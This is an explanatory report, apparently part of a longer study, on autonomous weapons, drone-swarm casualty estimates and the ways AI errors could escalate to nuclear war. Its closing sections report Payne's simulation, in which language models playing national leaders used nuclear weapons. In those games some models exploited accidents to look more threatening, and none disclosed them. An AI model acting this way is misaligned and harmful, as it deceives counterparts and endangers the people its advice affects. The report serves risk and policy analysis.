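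The directive requires designers to prepare for failures caused by jamming, false signals and poor communications. They must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which can be above the lowest possible level so that the weapon can still achieve its mission. With some exceptions, mainly for supervised defensive systems, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

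The directive requires further testing after any later change to the system, to show that critical safety features still work. This would be hard to apply to a weapon that changed its own targeting software every night. The directive does not cover cyber agents. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said other policies governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

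These requirements date from 2023 and may not last. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026 that could radically change the American approach, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. His memorandum also calls for contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system. That protects commanders from sabotage, but a supplier who discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the military to switch the system off.

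International rules are less advanced. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the experts will make recommendations on that too. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

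Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

It is also uncertain how much the instrument will require states to do to ensure that a weapon can be stopped. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, states were to limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon can operate, and how many attacks it can make. They were also to ensure that it could not significantly change its mission settings, even through learning, without a person's involvement. People had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it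 had to be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a drone with no radio link could comply if it had a timer to disable it.

The experts agreed on a later text in September 2026, but the Hindustan Times reported in October that it was still unpublished, so it is unclear whether these measures remain. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version affirms the need for human control and judgement but omits earlier references to design, development, predictability and reliability. Leaving out design matters because an army can't add an off switch or a timer to a drone that is already in the air. Turkey said at the same talks that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

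Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because autonomous and semi-autonomous drones can look identical. Inspectors would need to examine the software, which they might be able to do only after a strike, if the drone's computer survived.

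## Whether drone swarms could kill on a global scale

A small attack drone can usually kill only a few people, so killing a million would take a huge number of drones. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute estimated the cost of killing people with small autonomous drones that hunt individuals. Many writers call these drones slaughterbots, after a 2017 film by the institute. Aguirre thinks mass production could soon lower their price to $100 each. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones and costs $200. Doubling this to cover delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

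Both the price and the success rate are guesses. The essay *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, which treats the danger as very serious, says an attack drone costs $500 in current wars and 75 percent of the drones made today never reach their targets. On those figures, each death would take four drones and cost $4,000, if delivery still doubled the cost. The table scales both estimates proportionally to one million deaths, the threshold for a global catastrophe, and to all eight billion people.

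| Deaths | Aguirre's assumptions | $500 drones, a quarter succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 drones, $40 million | 400,000 drones, $400 million |
| One million | 2 million drones, $400 million | 4 million drones, $4 billion |
| Eight billion | 16 billion drones, $3.2 trillion | 32 billion drones, $32 trillion |

Many governments could afford the middle row. The Pentagon alone invested more than $6 billion in uncrewed systems over the past year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. But under Aguirre's assumptions, the bottom row would cost 32 times the $100 billion that Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, took as the most a superpower would spend on such a weapon.

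Turchin made a similar estimate using 2018 prices. Ten billion drones at $30 each, enough for every person with some to spare, would cost $300 billion, even if none failed and delivery were free. Turchin thought no superpower could afford this, but also argued that production on a vast scale could cut the price to about $1.30 per drone. So far, mass production has not brought prices that low. Ukraine and Russia have made millions of attack drones, which still cost hundreds of dollars each, partly because they carry enough explosive to damage vehicles.

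Aguirre mainly compared drones with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop. But a state that already has nuclear weapons can kill more cheaply with them than with drones. Maas and colleagues cite a price of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, Aguirre's figure for a strike on San Francisco, each death would cost about $80. Drones would appeal more to a government that couldn't get nuclear material, or that wanted to kill a particular group and keep the city. Aguirre fears that this ability to select victims makes drones more likely to be used.

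### Why a straight line misleads

Aguirre stopped at 100,000 deaths. Multiplying the estimate up to eight billion assumes that a second drone goes only to people the first one missed. Suppose instead that nobody can tell who is still alive, so two drones go after every person on Earth. Each has an even chance of success, so a quarter of the people escape both:

survivors = 8 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 billion

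Sending a third drone to each person would leave one billion people alive. The expected number of survivors would fall below one only after 33 drones per person, or 264 billion in all. A swarm that kept track of who had been killed would need far fewer, but its drones would have to share that information across the world while people tried to jam them.

The chance of success would also fall as the killing went on, because the first victims would be people outdoors in crowded cities, leaving survivors in cellars, on remote farms or on islands. Turchin gives small electric drones a flight time of about ten minutes and a range of one or two kilometres, so a larger vehicle would have to carry them most of the way. Even at 100 grams each, 16 billion drones would weigh 1.6 million tonnes. Turchin thinks only large cargo ships could deliver a billion drones.

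Shelter may help less than one would expect. Turchin argues that only a few thousand people could have very good protection. Millions more might be on warships or at defended military bases, but Turchin estimates that attacking them would take only about a billion drones, even at hundreds per person. Everyone else would have to leave their basements within days to find food. This is a reasonable point, but it requires drones that can wait or keep coming back for days, and the drones with a ten-minute battery can't do that.

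The war in Ukraine offers a rough test of whether deaths rise in proportion to the number of drones. Most of the drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera. Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said in June 2026 that Russian companies could make more than 15,000 of them a day, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026). That is about 5.5 million a year, or six for each of Ukraine's roughly 900,000 active military personnel. Ukraine still has an army, although at Aguirre's rate of two drones per death, a year's production could kill the whole force three times over.

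Soldiers are harder to kill than civilians. They have jammers, nets and trenches, most of them are not at the front, and Russia sends many of its drones against vehicles and equipment. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that an attacker who doesn't care whom the drones kill doesn't need most of the skill that fighting an army requires. It also argues that a drone could cause more than one death. Drones lying idle around a city could keep people indoors, without food or medical care, until the batteries ran out. So Aguirre's figure might be too low for an attack on one unprepared city, although it is surely too low a price for killing everyone.

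### How many drones there are

In 2023, Maas and colleagues judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill a million people in the near term, partly because armies bought so few attack drones. They cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones in the following decade.

Ukraine now makes that many drones in less than two hours, if its president's figures are right. Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was producing 10 million drones a year and wanted to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Most of them appear to be FPV drones. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said 8 to 9 million FPV drones were planned for 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce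 up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). The target for 2025 was 4.5 million. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that deliveries to the defence ministry's procurement agency had risen almost 3.7 times by October.

Russia's drone production is growing at a similar pace. President Vladimir Putin said the country made about 1.4 million drones in 2024, and Ukrainian intelligence believes it planned 7.3 million FPV drones for 2026, according to ZAXID.NET's *Росія різко наростила виробництво дронів, попри проблеми в оборонній промисловості* (2026). Russia's statistics agency recorded more than twice as much drone production in April 2026 as a year earlier.

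Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones may be the closest match to what Janes was counting. Orders rose from about 12,000 in 2024 to more than 100,000 in 2026, according to a Ukrainian intelligence official quoted in LB.ua's *Росія замовила понад 100 тисяч "Шахедів" на 2026 рік* (2026). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence sees the 2026 order as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. That order includes the Gerbera, a cheaper drone that Russia often uses as a decoy.

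The United States buys far fewer. The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of its latest competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). By November it had sent 1,300 one-way attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East this year. There are no reliable figures for China's military production. This is a large gap, because Chinese companies dominate the consumer drone market and could presumably make attack drones in similar numbers.

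Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate their own production and their enemy's, but these figures would have to be thousands of times too high for the 2019 forecast to be right. Janes was probably counting large military aircraft and not modified hobby drones, so its forecast may have been reasonable for those aircraft.

Maas and colleagues recognized that this could change. They noted that consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, and that a global catastrophe could become possible if all those supply chains switched to making weapons. Ukraine alone now makes twice that many drones a year. Maas and colleagues also doubted that giving each drone more firepower would make killing on that scale possible, because ammunition would then become the limit. That limit seems to be easing too, since ZAXID.NET reports that Russia planned 7.8 million drone warheads for 2026.

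So production no longer supports their verdict. At Ukraine's rate, the two million drones in Aguirre's estimate for a million deaths would take about ten weeks to make, and the four million in the more cautious estimate about five months. Other reasons for the verdict have held up better:

- People still pilot most of these drones or select their targets. An attack with two million of them would need a large workforce, and some of its members might refuse.
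- Almost all of the drones are in one war. A global catastrophe would need deaths in several regions, so someone would have to ship the drones there and launch them.
- States that want to threaten cities already have more destructive weapons.
- A terrorist group would find it very hard to prepare an attack of this size without anyone noticing.

The conclusion still looks right for terrorists, but for a large state it now depends much more on the state's aims and where it can deliver its drones than on how many it can build. The conclusion could change further if cheap targeting software removed the need for pilots.

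### The comparison with Hiroshima and Nagasaki

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Zachary Kallenborn's 2020 study for the US Air Force, distinguishes a swarm, whose members communicate and adjust to one another, from drones "en masse", which people pilot or program separately. By this test, even a million drones are not necessarily a swarm, and most of the drones in Ukraine are not part of one. An army can break up a swarm by jamming the signals between its drones, but this does nothing to drones that don't communicate with one another. The number of drones en masse is limited by how many their human controllers can manage.

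Small drone swarms have been feasible for years. In October 2016, the US military launched 103 small drones that flew in formation and made decisions together. Engineering students at MIT had created the drones, according to Kallenborn's *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (2021).

In the Air Force study, Kallenborn argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they can be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass harm and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. In a later passage quoted by Maas and colleagues, Kallenborn wrote that swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but would be unlikely to match most other major nuclear weapons.

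Kallenborn puts the deaths from the atomic bombings at roughly 90,000 to 146,000 in Hiroshima and 39,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki. Killing a million people would take between seven and eleven attacks as deadly as Hiroshima, spread over several regions. The comparison is hypothetical, since nobody has used a swarm in this way. The few real cases are much smaller. In January 2018, 13 homemade drones, which did not form a true swarm, attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it had stopped them all without injuries.

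According to an article for the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, states might simply hang nets everywhere if slaughterbots became common, though swarms could adapt. A city has no comparable way to protect itself from a nuclear explosion. Kallenborn therefore expects nuclear weapons to remain the more reliable deterrent, even if swarms can kill as many people as the smallest nuclear weapons.

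### Turchin and Denkenberger's conditions

Turchin turned the usual objections to the slaughterbot scenario into conditions that would have to be met before drone swarms became a global danger, and most of those conditions have not been met yet.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after effective small drones | Doubtful, as general-purpose AI has also advanced quickly |
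| A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1 | Not met |
| Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps on board larger ones | Met only by bigger and more expensive drones, such as the Shahed |
| Drones can get through defences and outnumber the people behind them | Not met on a global scale |
| States build huge swarms during an intense conflict or arms race, and may lose control through a cyberattack or a mistaken command | Partly met, as there is an arms race but no known stockpile for killing civilians worldwide |

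The condition about superintelligence is included because a system far more capable than people would be more dangerous than any drone, and would arrive before anyone had built enough drones. The price condition may be stricter than necessary because it is based on the cost of killing everyone. Killing a million people would be affordable with drones at $100 or even $500 each.

Turchin put the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1 percent, even allowing for arms races and falling prices. He gave no calculation or time period for this estimate, so it is best read as "unlikely but not negligible". Turchin thought it much more likely that drones would add to the damage of a world war.

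Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts the dangers by how capable the AI is, and finds that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level. According to Maas and colleagues, Turchin and Denkenberger accept that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk as drones get cheaper, and that a mistaken command to an autonomous army could do similar damage. But they expect that autonomous weapons are more likely to cause widespread instability than destruction on that scale.

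### A swarm that ignores its orders

All of these scenarios except the mistaken command require someone who wants the deaths. A government would have to build millions of drones designed to kill people, move them near cities in several regions and order the attack. If the drones then carried out the order, the catastrophe would result from weapons following their instructions.

A disobedient swarm starts with only the drones its army has already launched for another purpose. Suppose an army sends 10,000 autonomous drones against enemy positions, and a shared fault makes them attack anyone they detect. If half of them each kill one person, 5,000 people die. This would be among the worst military accidents in history, and the army's own troops might be among the first victims. But a million deaths would take 200 such launches, and commanders would stop launching long before that unless they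 didn't know what was happening.

The danger would be greater if an army kept millions of drones ready to launch at once. Turchin compares an accidental launch of such a force to the near misses with nuclear weapons. If the drones were already everywhere, a very short program that made them find and kill people repeatedly would be enough to cause a massacre, even without a clever AI. This is a good reason not to build such a force, and especially not to put it under one command. The size of the stockpile would still limit the number of deaths, and timers or restrictions on where each drone could fly would lower that limit.

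A swarm would need a source of energy to keep killing after the first attack. An FPV drone carrying explosives flies for about 15 minutes. Solar cells could recharge a drone without human help, but Turchin estimates that it would spend most of its time recharging and cover perhaps 10 kilometres a day. Such a drone could take years to cross a continent, and it could not cross an ocean.

Rearming is harder still, because most small attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, and replacements have to come from a factory. Without replacements, a swarm of a million drones that lost a fifth of its remaining drones each day to its own strikes, crashes and defences (an invented rate) would be down to about 1,200 after 30 days.

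Building more drones would require many people. The Ukrainian official quoted by LB.ua said that most critical parts in Russia's precision weapons come from abroad, some from American and European companies, and that Ukrainian strikes on factories can halt production of some weapons. Russia uses the resources of a large state to get around sanctions, but a malfunctioning swarm could not order parts or pay suppliers.

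Turchin imagines automated factories that build parts of other factories, and swarms that include their own repair and supply drones. An AI system that controlled all of this could keep a disobedient swarm going, but it would also have to buy materials, protect its power supply and keep people from interfering. Those tasks take much broader abilities than aiming a weapon does, and a system that had them would be dangerous even without drones.

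### Drones carrying chemical or biological agents

These calculations don't apply to drones carrying chemical or biological agents, because the number of deaths would depend mainly on the agent. Kallenborn points out that delivering an agent by drone does not change the agent itself. Maas and colleagues treat such drones as a separate danger. They think its scale is unclear, because it depends on the agent's potency and researchers have only begun to study the danger.

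The extreme case is a contagious disease released by drones, since it could keep spreading after the last drone had crashed. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk by Kallenborn, compares swarms to chemical weapons, possibly to low-yield nuclear weapons, and only to biological weapons that are not contagious. Killing more people with ordinary drones takes more drones.

A drone that ignored instructions could still release such an agent in the wrong place or after an order to stop. But a software fault can't arm an ordinary attack drone with one. Someone would first have to make the agent and load it, in breach of the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

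## From an automated error to nuclear war

If a drone's mistaken strike starts a war between nuclear powers, the damage depends less on the drone's warhead than on how people and machines on both sides respond. Such escalation is the most plausible way for a small failure to do global harm.

### From a wrong target to a nuclear alert

Imagine two nuclear-armed neighbours whose forces are already exchanging fire across a border.

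1. One country sends an autonomous drone to destroy air-defence radars near the front. The drone drifts off course, detects a similar signal and destroys a radar that warns the other country of nuclear attack.
2. Commanders on the other side see a gap in their warning network. They can't inspect the drone's software, and a navigation fault looks the same to them as the first move of a planned nuclear strike. If the drone had no radio link, the country that launched it may not know what happened either.
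3. Automated defences on one side fire at launchers and aircraft across the border, and those on the other side fire back. Within minutes both countries have lost far more than one radar.
4. Leaders who have only just heard about the radar put their nuclear forces on alert. Missile launchers leave their garages and submarines leave port. The other country's satellites detect this, and its leaders do the same.
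5. A new warning appears on a screen. Someone has a few minutes to decide whether it shows a real missile, with one radar fewer to check it against.

People can break this chain at several points, and have done so before. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and two days later India publicly blamed a technical malfunction. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, and early reports blamed Russia. NATO governments waited for evidence, which pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. These cases are good evidence that a mistaken strike does not have to start a war, even between nuclear powers. But in both cases the governments had hours or days to investigate, and the country hit was not already fighting the country it might have blamed.

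Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thinks researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Liao also worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machines' recommendations. That could make the second and fifth steps more dangerous, because software might label the lost radar an attack before anyone had considered whether it was an accident.

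### What the flash crash shows

The stock market has already had a crisis in which automated systems reacted to one another faster than people could confer. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American investment company began selling 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell at a target rate of 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

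High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the program sold more as volume rose. For example, if these firms pass 1,000 contracts around ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the program sells another 900. In one 14-second period, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up owning only about 200 more than before. The Dow Jones share index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9 percent below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

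The selling program followed its users' instructions. American regulators mostly blamed its interaction with the high-speed firms. Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders he intended to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Suppose each side programs its defences to answer an attack with slightly more force than it received. Either program might seem reasonable alone, but together they would keep escalating until one side ran out of weapons or somebody intervened.

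War differs from the market in ways that make it look both more and less dangerous. Prices stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In a war, deaths can't be reversed, no outside body can pause both sides at once, and a side that pauses alone may lose.

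However, trading programs all watch the same prices and can react within milliseconds, while weapons have to fly to their targets and eventually run out. Drones are also not connected to nuclear missiles the way trading programs are connected to each other. So the flash crash is a fairly good model for the third step above, in which automated defences fire at each other, but a poor one for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which people still make.

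### Six ways AI could raise nuclear risk

Maas and colleagues distinguish several kinds of escalation. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly takes a more violent step to gain an advantage. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act deliberately but on false information, for example after mistaking a stray drone for a first strike. In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two others into war. In accidental escalation, a combination of human and machine failures causes nuclear forces to act without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch.

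They then describe six ways in which AI could make one or more of these likelier:

1. **Automated decisions.** An AI system could authorise a launch, or choose the targets after a person has ordered one, without anyone checking its choices.
2. **Pressure on people.** Faster fighting leaves leaders less time to think. A state might also rush because it believes that its rival's AI is very fast, even if the rival has no such system.
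3. **Faults in supporting systems.** Nuclear forces depend on electricity grids, intelligence databases and transport. An AI failure in any of these could affect them indirectly.
4. **False information.** Convincing forgeries could mislead leaders or the public during a crisis, and a third party could use them to provoke a war.
5. **Cyberattacks.** AI could help an attacker break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. Many of these networks also serve ordinary forces, so a state might mistake an attack on its conventional systems for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.
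6. **A weaker deterrent.** Cheap underwater drones might track the submarines that a country relies on to retaliate, which could tempt its enemy to strike first. Drones that only watched nuclear forces could have a similar effect, since their owner might seem to be preparing an attack.

Only the first of these gives a machine control over nuclear weapons, and Maas and colleagues found few states that seemed interested in it. They also cited an argument that AI would struggle to choose nuclear targets because there are too few reliable pictures of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train it on. Image recognition has improved since they wrote in 2023, so political reluctance is now probably the more important barrier.

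The stray drone in the example above would act mainly in the second and sixth ways, by leaving leaders less time and making them fear for their ability to retaliate. Maas and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They think the danger depends on how quickly a country can launch its weapons, how old its control systems are, and whether rivals talk to each other.

### Petrov's judgement and the Soviet "Dead Hand"

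Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars had detected nothing, but it was too early for them to rule out an attack. He later said he had been about 50 percent sure. Investigators found that the system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

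It is not certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, or that a machine in his place would have started one. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars whatever he told them. A programmer could also have written a rule to distrust any report of an attack with fewer than 50 missiles. But someone would have had to think of that rule in advance, and an enemy who learned of it could have launched 49. Petrov could use knowledge that the computer lacked to judge whether its report made sense.

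The Soviet Union was then building a system that would leave much less to human judgement. Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand", entered service in the mid-1980s. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the leadership in Moscow, it could trigger retaliation with most of the country's nuclear arsenal. As Maas and colleagues note, it still included a small number of human operators, so it was only partly automatic. These officers sat in a protected bunker and could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the missiles below.

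There is a serious argument that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy the chain of command has to decide within minutes whether to believe a warning. If retaliation is certain even after the leader's death, the leader can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Petrov's false alarm could not have triggered Perimeter by itself, because Perimeter required signs of nuclear explosions and the alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds.

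But the system replaced the danger of a hasty decision with the danger of a misleading signal during a crisis. If terrorists had detonated a nuclear bomb in Moscow at such a time, the officers in the bunker could have detected the explosion and lost contact with the leadership. They would then have had to decide whether a war had begun, with almost nobody left to ask. An AI system in their place would have no more information than they did. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it.

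### Payne's experiment with three language models

No one has seen how AI would behave in a real nuclear crisis, but researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

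The two invented states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a larger army. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

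| What happened | Games out of 21 |
|---|---|
| At least one side made nuclear signals, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Both sides made nuclear signals | 20 |
| At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets | 20 |
| At least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, meaning threats to destroy cities | 16 |

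Public summaries have mixed up some of these figures, probably because two of them are 95 percent. The figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. At least one side did so in every game. Tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95 percent of games. The only game without it was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which played 40 cautious turns without going beyond signals.

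The true number of games with tactical use might be slightly below 20. Payne counted every move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, but two of the moves above that level are threats. A game in which a model threatened cities without using a nuclear weapon could therefore count as one with tactical use.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's rule for accidents, although some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe both cases as its own choices.

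### How the accidents worked

When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more violent action, one to three steps higher on the list of options. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Payne intended this to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an officer acting without permission. Only the side that suffered the accident was told about it, so the opponent saw the action without knowing it was accidental.

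Payne chose these rates for the game, and they are not estimates of how often real nuclear forces fail. But small risks build up over a long crisis. At 10 percent per move, the chance of at least one accident in 20 nuclear-level moves is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Accidents happened in 18 of Payne's 21 games.

In one game, GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini with a deadline approaching. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes by three steps to an attack on the capital and other cities. Gemini had predicted an ordinary military offensive.

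Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did. Some tried to use the confusion to look more dangerous. Their opponents assumed the accidents were deliberate and often took them as proof that the other leader was reckless. India, by contrast, publicly admitted its accident in 2022, which gave Pakistan a reason not to retaliate.

No model disobeyed its instructions in Payne's game. Payne asked the models to lead a state through a crisis, and they did so by threatening and using nuclear weapons. The game's rules caused the accidents. A military AI could therefore push a crisis towards nuclear war while doing the job its operators gave it, and an off switch would help only if the operators realised in time that the AI's advice was bad.

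Good behaviour in one setting also did not guarantee good behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in about one in six games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was.

### Objections to the experiment

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that people have misunderstood what games between language models can show. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie studies wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They consider it a "category error" to treat these games as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people make decisions, while these games provide evidence about models.

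Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, most of which concerns threats, resolve and deterrence. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. They keep their doubts for private meetings, which are not in the models' training data. Panda and Reddie admit that this explanation is hard to test, because nobody can see exactly why a model chose a move.

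Their first point is right about human leaders, and Payne largely agrees. It is less reassuring about AI advisers, because a general who relied on a model's advice would need to know how models behave. The second point explains the danger but doesn't remove it. If models escalate because of the text they were trained on, an army that used one would get the same bias.

Leo Keay objects that Payne's scenarios are too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, he describes running hundreds of simulations with more realistic detail, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the regional war, and it often stayed limited. Stalemates and pauses were more common than decisive victories.

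Some of Keay's simulations stayed limited, which is evidence against the idea that models always escalate rapidly to all-out nuclear war. But Keay's article doesn't give the share that did, and the method required the model to weigh escalation against restraint each time. That requirement might be a good safety measure, but it also makes restraint more likely. Even a limited nuclear war could kill a very large number of people.

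The scenarios in Payne's experiment, by contrast, encouraged aggression. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The scoring also rewarded aggression. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently when given the same scenarios, so the wording can't explain everything. When told that an enemy strike was coming, Claude noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by pulling its forces back. In the same scenario against a different opponent, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. Claude's doubts were rather like Petrov's, but it still threatened cities in most of its games.

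The experiment had only 21 games, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat. It is reasonable evidence that these models could escalate badly under pressure, but very weak evidence about how often future military systems would do so.

### What leaders have promised

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, but it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow (Asia Financial, *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*).

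The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader, whereas the 2024 statement mentions only the decision. A president who had three minutes to approve an attack that an AI system recommended, on the basis of an AI system's warning, would arguably still satisfy the 2024 statement.

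President Donald Trump and Xi reached a new understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is wider than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional weapons, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons.

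The understanding is also much less firm. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua did report that Xi had told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and they have not settled which actions count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Sending one drone to attack one radar would probably not count as major, so the example that starts this chain of events could happen without breaking the agreement.

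Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin that day. The three repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps for limiting their arsenals or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

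Better communication might be more effective than a general promise at stopping a mistake from spreading. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. In November Xi proposed a crisis mechanism that would include Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Such a channel would let one government tell another that a drone had gone astray, but the first government would have to know about the fault, and the second would have to believe the explanation before its own weapons responded.

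### How many people would die

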